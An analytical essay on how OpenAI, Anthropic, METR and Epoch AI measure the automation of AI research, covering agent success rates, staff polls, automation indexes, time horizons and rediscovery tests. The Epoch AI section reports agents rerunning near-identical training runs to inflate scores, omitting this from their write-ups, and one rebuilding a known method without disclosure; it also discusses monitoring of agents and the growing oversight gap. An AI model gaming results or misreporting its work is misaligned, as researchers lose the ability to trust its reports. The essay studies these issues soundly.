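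A waiting period slows development more when generations of models follow each other quickly. Suppose each generation takes 60 days to develop, and work on it can't begin until the previous model is available to help. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 74 days and reduce the pace by about 19%, while a 60-day wait would halve it. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model. On these assumptions, a 14-day wait would offset only a small part of a doubling in pace, but it would give Anthropic two weeks to test each model before using it to develop the next.

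Amodei said that AI couldn't yet build its successors without human intervention but might soon be able to. In its early November filing, Anthropic said it didn't currently expect to be able to let Claude build its successors safely without meaningful human oversight, and was considering changes to its policy to keep people in control (UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*). A rule that keeps people in control would limit what AI may do at the company, so Anthropic could apply it without first measuring whether research had sped up.

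## How OpenAI and Anthropic measure the automation of their own research

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish figures on the automation of their own research that are not directly tied to a safety threshold. OpenAI estimates how often its coding agents finish the tasks researchers give them, and has polled its staff on what they would give up to keep those agents. Anthropic rates how much of its research its model Claude does. Most of these figures describe people and AI working together, so they don't show what either would produce alone. However, one of OpenAI's polls comes fairly close to a removal test.

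### The research intern and the automated researcher

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that the company's AI would do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, according to The Information. On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an intern-level system, by which it means one that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The more advanced system, an automated researcher still due in March 2028, would work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

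These definitions are closer to job descriptions than to thresholds. OpenAI's definition of an intern sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how often a person may step in, so an agent that finished one in ten three-day tasks, with a researcher correcting it every few hours, might qualify. The longest tasks for which OpenAI highlighted results would take a person four to eight hours. A person had intervened at least once in over half of the tasks of that length that agents completed successfully.

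Both definitions also assume that people stay in charge. OpenAI says its staff still choose what to research and which findings to follow up, and make the final decisions on scaling up, pausing or releasing a system. An automated researcher could do everything OpenAI hopes for in 2028 and still produce nothing without supervision. AI research would then not even have reached adequacy.

### How often agents finish a task

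For the September report, OpenAI had an AI agent review researchers' sessions with their coding agents. The reviewing agent estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether the coding agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. On 18 November, OpenAI published a second report, also called *Research acceleration*, with more detail and a revised method. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

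Success varied much more by activity. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report.

| Activity | Tasks completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
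| Writing code for inference, which runs finished models | 25% |

October's success rate was 11 percentage points lower on tasks of four to eight hours than on tasks of two to four hours, while success rates for the activities in the table differ by as much as 54 points. Some of that difference may come from length, if monitoring tasks tend to be short. But the larger gap between activities fits the results for freelance work, where the type of project mattered more than how long it took a person.

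A company that needs reliable results can delegate much less. Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about nine minutes. He had already adjusted OpenAI's success rates upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests.

OpenAI warns that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Suppose agents always complete 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference tasks. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the delegated tasks to three-fifths, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 57%, even though the agents haven't improved at either kind of task. Grouping tasks by length doesn't remove this effect, because each group includes both easy and hard kinds of work.

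Some evidence suggests that the mix did change in this way. In September, OpenAI reported that agent use had grown notably since January in technical help and monitoring, the two activities with the highest success rates in the table. But it also found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the average. OpenAI could separate the two effects by calculating each activity's success rate every month and averaging the rates, weighted by each activity's share in March.

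The rates also cover only work that researchers chose to give to agents. If researchers keep the tasks they expect agents to fail, agents could complete 46% of the tasks they receive but a much smaller share of all research tasks. Using an AI to judge success also calls for caution, since the AI judge for the Remote Labor Index gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times the score that people gave it. Success is easier to judge if OpenAI's judge considers only tasks with a known outcome.

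### Much more agent use, slightly faster progress

Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. In October, they ran for 5.7 workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). At busy times, over two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least 16.

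Spending rose even faster. Finance.ua's *OpenAI розкрила, скільки її дослідники витрачають на ШІ-агентів для програмування* reports that the median researcher used $162 worth of agent work a day in July and $2,400 worth in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth, roughly double the September figure.

These all measure input, and an agent may spend hours on a dead end or on a check that nobody would have paid a person to do. OpenAI also measures progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year for the leading models since late 2024, so OpenAI's pace is only about 17% faster. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and OpenAI's models score higher on OpenAI's version of the index. The latest models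 also can't fully reflect research done with October's agents. Still, OpenAI's figures don't show anything close to the doubling that METR found at Anthropic.

OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind agent use, because the least automatable tasks will take up more of researchers' time and become the bottlenecks. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025, so agents don't account for all of the increase.

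Agents seem to have relieved one bottleneck, technical support. Posts to a main internal support channel have fallen by more than half since January, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions have moved. Attendance has also fallen at the office hours that several teams held for colleagues with faulty experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. AI has replaced help that people used to give, though those people still work at the company on other things.

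### Where the main ideas came from

OpenAI also asked researchers to identify who had come up with the main ideas behind its recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers who worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every idea they considered central and said AI had only helped implement those ideas.

The answers changed somewhat for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on the day of the November report. Some pre-training researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had supplied the main idea, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models, Infobae reports.

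Putting a percentage on AI's share of the ideas would be unwise. An agent that quickly ruled out nine ideas would have contributed to the success of the tenth, but nobody would name it as the source. Researchers may also remember their own part more clearly than the agent's. Even so, if people supplied nearly all the main ideas, removing those people would probably do great damage to the research within one generation of models, unless agents could come up with their own ideas when they had to.

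Many of the researchers think people are still better at choosing promising directions and at judging code, data and scientific writing. Some complained that agents produce "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone uses it in a larger experiment. But one pre-training researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

### Giving up colleagues to keep the agents

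For the November report, OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power.

The headcount question resembles the removal test because it sets the loss of people against the loss of AI. In the notation used for Cotra's thresholds, let A′ stand for whatever tools a team would have left without frontier agents. The median researcher is then roughly indifferent between these two situations:

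Y(0.6H, A) ≈ Y(H, A′)

Parity would mean that the agents alone did at least as well as the full team with A′:

Y(0, A) ≥ Y(H, A′)

A researcher who believed that AI agents had reached parity with the people on their team should have been willing to give up 100% of its headcount to keep the agents. The median researcher would give up only 40%, which suggests that most of the teams are short of parity.

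They are not necessarily 40% of the way there, because the same answer can describe very different teams, depending on how people and AI combine. In the table, 100 is the output of the full team without frontier agents.

| How people and agents combine | Full team with agents | Agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| Their contributions add up | 140 | 40 |
| Agents multiply output, which is proportional to headcount | 167 | 0 |
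| Agents multiply output, which grows as headcount to the power 0.4 | 123 | 0 |

In each case, a team that lost 40% of its people but kept its agents would produce 100, the same as the full team without agents. But the agents could produce something by themselves only in the first row.

The answer about computing power gives a rough check. Suppose a team's output varies as headcount to the power α and computing power to the power 1 − α, so that doubling both doubles output. If keeping the agents is worth 40% of the people and also 30% of the computing power, then

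0.6^α = 0.7^(1 − α)

This holds when α is about 0.41, which implies that agents make a team about 23% faster (last row of the table). That is not far from the 17% by which OpenAI's progress exceeds Epoch AI's trend. I would not read much into the agreement, since the inputs are medians of guesses and many other formulas might fit.

 

The median answer means that six people with agents do about as much work as ten without, so each person is about 1.7 times as productive. Greenblatt's private estimate in August was the same. In the informal polls that The Indian Express describes, Anthropic's staff estimated that they were about 12 times as productive. The companies' tools differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. People seem to give much lower figures when they have to name something they would give up in exchange.

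The trade-off OpenAI put to its staff was hypothetical, though. Some may still have been reluctant to give up colleagues, while others may have imagined losing only the least useful 40% of the team. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey at Anthropic, it objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions, and said its own research had found such answers hard to calibrate. OpenAI's question is more concrete, but most of those objections still apply.

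Three months is also short enough that the test could overstate what the agents can do, because a team could put off anything that only its absent members knew how to do. Any removal test that measures output too soon has this problem.

The choice of fallback tools probably has the opposite effect. Researchers who gave up "frontier" agents might expect to keep last year's, in which case their answers cover only the latest improvements and not everything AI contributes. Researchers can switch models quickly. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons, and the computing power that Astra-class models used in one kind of training fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed. If the fallback had been the tools of 2020, which is Greenblatt's baseline, researchers might have traded away much more than 40% of their colleagues.

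The question also leaves 60% of the team to direct the agents, and the rest of the company to help. Losing the last few people would do far more harm than losing the first few if only those last few could choose experiments or notice that an agent had gone wrong. OpenAI could learn more by asking whether staff would give up the whole team for a year rather than use only a named set of older tools. It could also ask a few teams to work without agents for a month and compare their results with those of similar teams.

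### The newest model or an engineer

In another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having help from a mid-career human engineer plus a 2024 model. This choice closely matches OpenAI's High safety threshold, which also involves a mid-career engineer and a 2024 baseline. If the 28 were a random sample, more than 80% of all researchers would very probably share this preference.

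Unlike the headcount question, the poll specifies the older tools, but it is much further from a removal test because the researcher stays in both cases and the model only has to be worth more than one assistant. An agent that ran experiments all night but needed new instructions every morning could easily meet that standard.

The two polls are not fully consistent. If extra engineers were as useful as existing colleagues, ten researchers with the newest model would be worth more than 20 people with 2024 models, and five would be worth more than ten. A team should then be willing to give up at least half its people to keep its agents, not 40%. But colleagues who know the project are probably worth more than a newly assigned engineer, and researchers may have expected to fall back on something better than a 2024 model. With samples this small, the difference may also be due to chance.

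Cost could also change the preference. At list prices, a median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day, or $600,000 over 250 working days, which isn't obviously cheaper than an engineer. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic measures how work is divided between people and AI, rather than how often AI succeeds. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 to AL5, where AL stands for "automation level". The table draws on the descriptions in Raj's *AI is now building AI* and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

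| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | All of the work |
| AL1 and AL2 | Gives some help, short of doing large parts of the task | Most of the work |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of the task | Direct the AI closely |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of the task from start to finish | Give a high-level prompt and supervise |
| AL5 | Everything, from identifying the problem to deploying a solution | Nothing |

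Epoch AI developed the scale with a list of more than sixty tasks in AI research, in six categories from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. OpenAI uses the same categories to sort what its agents do, and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of their output. Anthropic rated its own work by examining internal records, including Slack messages, and having its models assign the levels.

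By this measure, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. In August, more than 90% was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5. Subtracting the 26% that Claude led leaves at least 64% at AL3. Infobae was still citing the August figure in late November.

At AL4, a person still chooses the task and supervises the work, so "leads" somewhat overstates the AI's role. The supervision can't always be close, since about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Automated monitors check the agents' actions for danger and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which about 50 reach a person. This monitoring is meant to catch misconduct, so someone still has to judge whether the research is good.

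The rise to 26% could exaggerate how much changed in six months. If a lot of work was just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved much of it to AL4. AI may also add work instead of taking it over. Suppose a laboratory does 100 tasks a month, all led by people, and then has agents run 35 extra checks that nobody would otherwise have run. AI now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, but people do as much work as before.

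Using Claude to rate Claude's work adds another uncertainty. A model might mistake a confident Slack summary for evidence that an agent did the task well, or miss corrections that a researcher didn't write down. If Anthropic uses a newer model for each round of ratings, the standard may shift between rounds. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If people rated a sample of the same records, their ratings would show how large the problem is. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor its key metrics, but Naam complains that it has published much less detailed data than OpenAI.

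Even a perfectly accurate index wouldn't show how close Anthropic is to parity. Claude could lead 100% of the work and still be unable to choose a task, so the company would stop without its people. The index could also stay low after parity if Anthropic kept people in charge of work that AI could do tolerably without them. AL5 is closer to what a removal test measures, because it requires AI to find the problem as well as solve it. If Anthropic began to report AL5 work in deciding what to research, that would be better evidence of adequacy than a further rise in AL4.

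### How much of the code AI writes

The share of merged code written by AI is the most widely quoted measure of this kind, but also the least informative. *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This does not mean that Claude did four-fifths of the programming.

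Writing most of the code doesn't mean that Claude has overtaken programmers. Compilers, the programs that translate what programmers write into instructions for a processor, have produced nearly all such instructions for decades. Nobody thinks they overtook programmers, because a compiler produces nothing until someone has decided what the program should do. Claude does much more than a compiler, but its share of the code doesn't measure how much more. The share would be 80% whether engineers described every function in detail for Claude to type out or gave it a goal on Monday and came back on Friday.

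The share of code AI writes also doesn't show how much time it saves. Suppose engineers spend 30% of their time writing code, and AI does 80% of that writing instantly. This frees 24% of their time, making them about 1.3 times as fast. If checking the AI's code takes half the time saved, they are only about 1.14 times as fast. As Claude produced more code at Anthropic, human review became the constraint, which the company called a textbook case of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

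Counting code has similar problems. OpenAI ships several times as much code per active contributor as it did before 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work*. But AI can write far more code than a job needs, as with the Riemann proof, which others cut to less than half a percent of its original length. OpenAI cautions that the amount of code is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because nobody knows how it relates to research progress.

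The share of code written by AI also can't rise much further once it passes 80%. After that, the time engineers spend directing the AI could still fall from several hours a day to almost none, which would matter far more for adequacy or parity but would barely change the share.

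## Independent tests of AI's ability to do AI research

Most company figures describe AI working under researchers' direction. Outsiders can instead give an AI system a research task, let it work alone, and compare the result with what people achieve. The smallest tests involve fixing bugs that would take a person a few minutes, and the largest require a discovery worth publishing. AI has done worse on tests that cover more of the research process, though there have been few large tests.

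### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called the paper's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

The original version used 170 tasks. The 66 shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 97 take between a minute and about 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to find a fault in the input files for a molecular simulation. The remaining seven are machine learning research problems that take about eight hours each. A program scores every task.

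METR paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. Their roughly 800 attempts took 2,529 hours. METR defines a task's length as the time taken by the people who succeeded. On the two groups of longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, so many tasks would look longer if METR also counted the hours spent on failed attempts.

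AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures. If t is the length of a task for a person, the agent's chance of completing it is

P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time was roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon, which makes β about 0.86. The table uses that value for an agent with a 10-hour horizon.

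| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the agent completes it |
|---|---|
| 6.5 minutes | 98% |
| 47 minutes | 90% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 50 hours | 20% |

The first row is only an extrapolation, because METR would need far more tasks to measure such high success rates. But it shows why a 10-hour horizon doesn't mean a company can hand over 10-hour tasks. If nobody will check the work and mistakes would be serious, only tasks of a few minutes may be safe to delegate.

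The hours in a 10-hour horizon measure how long a task takes a human, not how long the agent can work alone. An agent that completes a 10-hour task usually needs much less time, and an agent with a five-minute horizon could run for a week without making progress.

### Whose hours, and on what kind of task

The people METR timed were skilled but new to each project. On some of METR's own programming work, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A 10-hour horizon measured against contractors could therefore correspond to between 33 minutes and 2 hours of a maintainer's time. Researchers at an AI company are more like the maintainers, since they know their own code and what their colleagues have already tried.

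This may explain part of the gap that Naam found between benchmarks and real work. Naam estimated METR-style horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At an 80% success rate, these horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If the companies' estimates assume a person who already knows the project, the factor of 5 to 18 would reduce OpenAI's gap to between about 2 and 7 times. That is still large, and the obvious possible explanation for the rest is that benchmark tasks are easy to check.

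As described earlier, Greenblatt estimated that AI's time horizon on easily checked software tasks is about 20 times its horizon on METR's suite, though METR's original suite was also fairly easy to check. Companies can train AI on any task that a program can score, so AI gets far more practice at these tasks than at research whose value becomes clear only a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems, but about a year of earlier data is too little to rule out an acceleration there.

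Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while someone is working on it. AI did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but it improved at a similar rate on both. If that holds for research in general, forecasts based on benchmarks are too early by a fixed amount. For example, if benchmarks overstate AI's time horizon by a factor of 20, the delay would be about 4.3 doublings, or 17 months if horizons double every four months. The delay would be much longer if AI improved more slowly on messy work, and the tasks METR used then were not messy enough to show whether it does.

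Horizons vary even more between fields. METR has found that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks that require operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. AI research includes several kinds of work, so a single number can't describe all of it.

The commenter who doubted Greenblatt's software results suggested measuring the length of a year-long project differently, by the shortest time each member of a very large team would have to stay for it to succeed. Rebuilding an existing program might need only a day from each person, but finding a new training method might need months from at least one of them, since nobody could pick up the half-formed idea from a colleague's notes.

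An AI that rebuilt the program would have done a year of work by METR's measure and a day of work by this one. I think the second number is more informative about parity. An AI company can already run as many agents as its chips allow, but it may lack an agent that can do the part of the work that can't be divided among them. The second number is hard to measure because few people would pay a thousand programmers for a day each. A cheaper version of the test could give one project to twenty programmers working in relay.

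A long time horizon can't confirm even adequacy, because someone else has chosen the goal and written the scoring program for every task. A short horizon is more informative, because an AI that still failed at most day-long programming tasks would be very unlikely to qualify as an automated coder, however many copies a company ran.

### METR's capability update of November 2026

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. Most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates, based on a larger suite of tasks, for 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error, so the change of suite didn't undermine the earlier results.

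The larger suite soon became too easy as well. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). To find where an agent's success rate falls to half, METR needs both tasks the agent usually completes and tasks it usually fails, but Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. The top of the interval is about 13 times the bottom, or around 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months, so METR couldn't tell from the estimate whether Opus 4.6 was ahead of the trend or behind it.

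*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR on 20 November, presents new results for publicly available models. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones. It also reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

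Two of the new tests directly require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The first result matters more for AI research. Developers test their models to decide which changes to keep, so a company without people would need AI that could invent good tests once the old ones became too easy. The result counts less against AI if the same judges would have rejected most designs by people outside METR. Employees know which evaluations METR already has and what it wants next, and a capable outsider might fail without that knowledge. An agent inside an AI company could at least search the company's internal records.

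Rating philosophical arguments is further from an AI company's daily work, but it is a useful test because no program can supply the right answer, which is also true of choosing a research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who has been sceptical of forecasts of rapid automation, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

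Measurement is difficult partly because it is expensive. If METR wanted three people to complete each of ten month-long tasks, it would have to pay for about 5,000 hours of work, twice the total for its original study, and more if half the attempts failed. It could instead estimate how long the tasks take people, but any error in those estimates would carry over into the time horizon it calculates. Open-ended work also needs expert judges, who may disagree.

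These judgement tests could provide evidence against adequacy that time horizons can't. If AI keeps failing at an activity essential to research, and more time or more copies don't help, then AI research would stop without people. One round of failures with current models isn't enough to show this. If an AI passed, that would remove one obstacle, but others would still need to be tested.

### Trials with working programmers

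METR has also tested whether AI makes programmers faster in their ordinary work. In its first trial, in 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Tasks took them 19% longer with AI, though afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. This is a good reason to be careful with surveys in which AI company staff estimate their own gains.

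METR updated its findings in February 2026, after a second trial with newer tools. Developers who returned from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less. The AI Futures Project cites these results as speed-ups of roughly 1.2 and 1.04. The study lost some developers who didn't want to work without AI, and METR found that others held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand, so the trial missed many of the cases in which AI helped most.

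This problem will get worse as people depend more on AI, because a trial like this takes it away for half of their tasks and fewer people will agree to that. By the time coding is close to parity, the only volunteers may be people whom AI helps little. METR has been looking at substitutes, such as having a program analyse the transcripts of developers' sessions with coding agents (METR). Transcripts only show the work done with AI, so somebody still has to guess how long it would have taken without it.

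The trials can't confirm adequacy or parity because both halves involve a person. A true speed-up of 1.2 would be some evidence against parity in coding, since it is far below the doubling expected at parity if the contributions of people and AI are simply additive. But they may not be additive, and the measured 1.2 is probably an underestimate.

### People and agents on the same budget

One METR measure, applied to a single problem, comes much closer to a removal test. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The budget covers wages, the cost of running the AI and the computing power for experiments.

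METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each step. Both methods gave estimates of about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or around $2,500 at $150 an hour. Contributors spent most of those hours on ideas that failed.

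Six models then started from a record set in March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be chance variation. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. People would be expected to gain about 4% for $10,000.

The best agent matched people on small budgets but fell well short on larger ones. People would gain about 1.3% for $3,300. The agent matched them up to that point but finished on 1.5%, so it had almost stopped improving by the end. This is what we would expect if AI is quick to find the easy improvements but bad at finding the next ones. The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many weren't very original.

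The result depends heavily on the wage. If people cost $420 an hour instead of $150, the 16 hours they need for a 1% gain would cost about $6,700. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about the same per 1%, since it gained 1.5% for $10,000. Some researchers at the leading companies earn more than $420 an hour, though they might need fewer than 16 hours. METR stresses that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain.

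It also isn't clear whether to compare the $3,300 with a company's total research budget or with its budget for each problem. A company that spends billions on research is far above $3,300 in total, but it could divide the money among thousands of small problems if it had that many worth solving. On this evidence, AI could be at parity with humans in a company whose research consisted mostly of small, separate improvements, but far below it in one that depended on a few hard problems.

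### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval requires more of agents than the speedrun, which gives them a clear goal and a well-developed starting point. Epoch AI gave agents the problem behind a recent paper without showing them the solution (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had to invent their own method for the same stage of training, program it, run experiments and decide what to try next. Their goal was to beat a strong existing method, and Epoch AI compared their gains with SDPO's.

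GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper, each got 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Fable 5's method produced no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gains on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar training times and excluded gains that broke the rules, the figure fell to 15%. The remaining gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned.

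Both agents also made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score. If a useless method's scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs would be about 1.5 points above the method's true average. The agents' transcripts show that both knew the repeated runs would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the runs only in passing, and Sol left them out of its write-up.

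Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and both showed signs of remembering it. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without disclosing it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these models matched the original result, so models seem to have trouble carrying out good ideas as well as coming up with them.

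Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research. That seems right for independent projects, but the comparison with SDPO sets a higher bar for the agents than it appears to, because Epoch AI chose SDPO after it had succeeded. Many capable researchers must have worked on training methods over the same period and found nothing as good. If one competent project in 20 produced a gain that large, two competent researchers given one attempt each would both fail about 90% of the time. To find out whether agents are worse than people, Epoch AI would need to give several researchers the same problem and the same number of processor hours.

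The misleading reports are more worrying than the low scores. If agents are right one time in 20 but report their failures accurately, a company can run a thousand of them and keep the successes. Otherwise, someone has to check all thousand results. In a company without people, other AI systems would have to do the checking, and they might have the same faults.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) reached a similar result with a different kind of judge. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two papers that hadn't yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Authors who have spent months on a question may be hard to satisfy with a different approach, but they are also best placed to notice when an answer misses the point.

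Neither study rules out adequacy, which would require only very slow progress. They are stronger evidence against parity, because the people who would remain without AI do produce papers like SDPO. But the studies cover only one training method and two unpublished papers, so a few successes by the next generation of models would quickly change this assessment.

### The pace of a whole company

METR's assessment of Anthropic covered far more of the research process but no longer tested AI by itself. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) explains how METR concluded that AI had caused most of the doubling in pace. The test scores of Anthropic's models, including three unreleased ones, rose about twice as fast from around October 2025. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the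 acceleration, but METR didn't think they could explain why it had lasted.

This is reasoning by elimination, so it depends on the list of alternatives being complete. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The argument also depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that, with public models alone, someone could argue that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

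Infobae reports that METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later speed-up look larger. If a company used to gain 10 points a year and now gains 20, its pace has doubled, but if 13 points would have been normal, it is only about 1.5 times the usual pace. Infobae also reports that METR's view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and that METR said it had no confidence in its conclusion that none would stop progress over the next 12 months. This uncertainty weakens the evidence against Newman's argument.

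Anthropic's staff told METR in interviews that research was advancing mainly through AI-assisted work, not fully autonomous work, though there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. This is the most useful finding for a removal test because it suggests that losing the people would still be very damaging. The assessment can therefore support a threshold based on pace, such as Anthropic's own, but it can't confirm parity.

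Critics quoted by Mother Jones question how far METR can act as a check on Anthropic while depending on the company's cooperation. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. This access should produce better evidence, but Anthropic still decides who gets it.

### Lists and measures for the whole field

A company's test scores show how fast it is progressing but not which work AI has taken over. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) lists the activities that Anthropic and OpenAI have since used in their own reports. O*NET, the official American database of occupations, is too vague for this purpose. For example, one of its tasks for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe almost anything they do.

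Epoch AI's list of more than sixty tasks is much more specific. Its category for running things, for example, has separate groups for watching training runs and repairing them when they fail, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping finished models available to users. Epoch AI split a task in two if it thought AI would automate the parts at very different times. It was especially careful with tasks that need research taste, such as deciding whether to use a training method on a larger scale, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them.

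Epoch AI also used its own judgement to rate current AI on each task, on the 0-to-5 scale that Anthropic later adopted. Averaging these ratings would be a mistake, because if 59 tasks were at level 5 and one essential task was at 0, the average would be 4.9 but the field would still stop without people. The lowest ratings matter most for adequacy, but even they could mislead, since a company run by AI might not need every task on the list. Epoch AI's example is writing memos to summarise results, which AI systems may not need to do if they can share what they know in other ways.

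*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes more than a dozen measures for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. Some concern the extent of automation, such as how researchers spend their time and how many of them there are. Others concern whether people can keep up: how often AI's mistakes get past review, how often AI systems try to subvert the research process, and what AI has permission to do. The paper defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. This gap can grow even if reviewers work as hard as before, because faster research gives them more to review.

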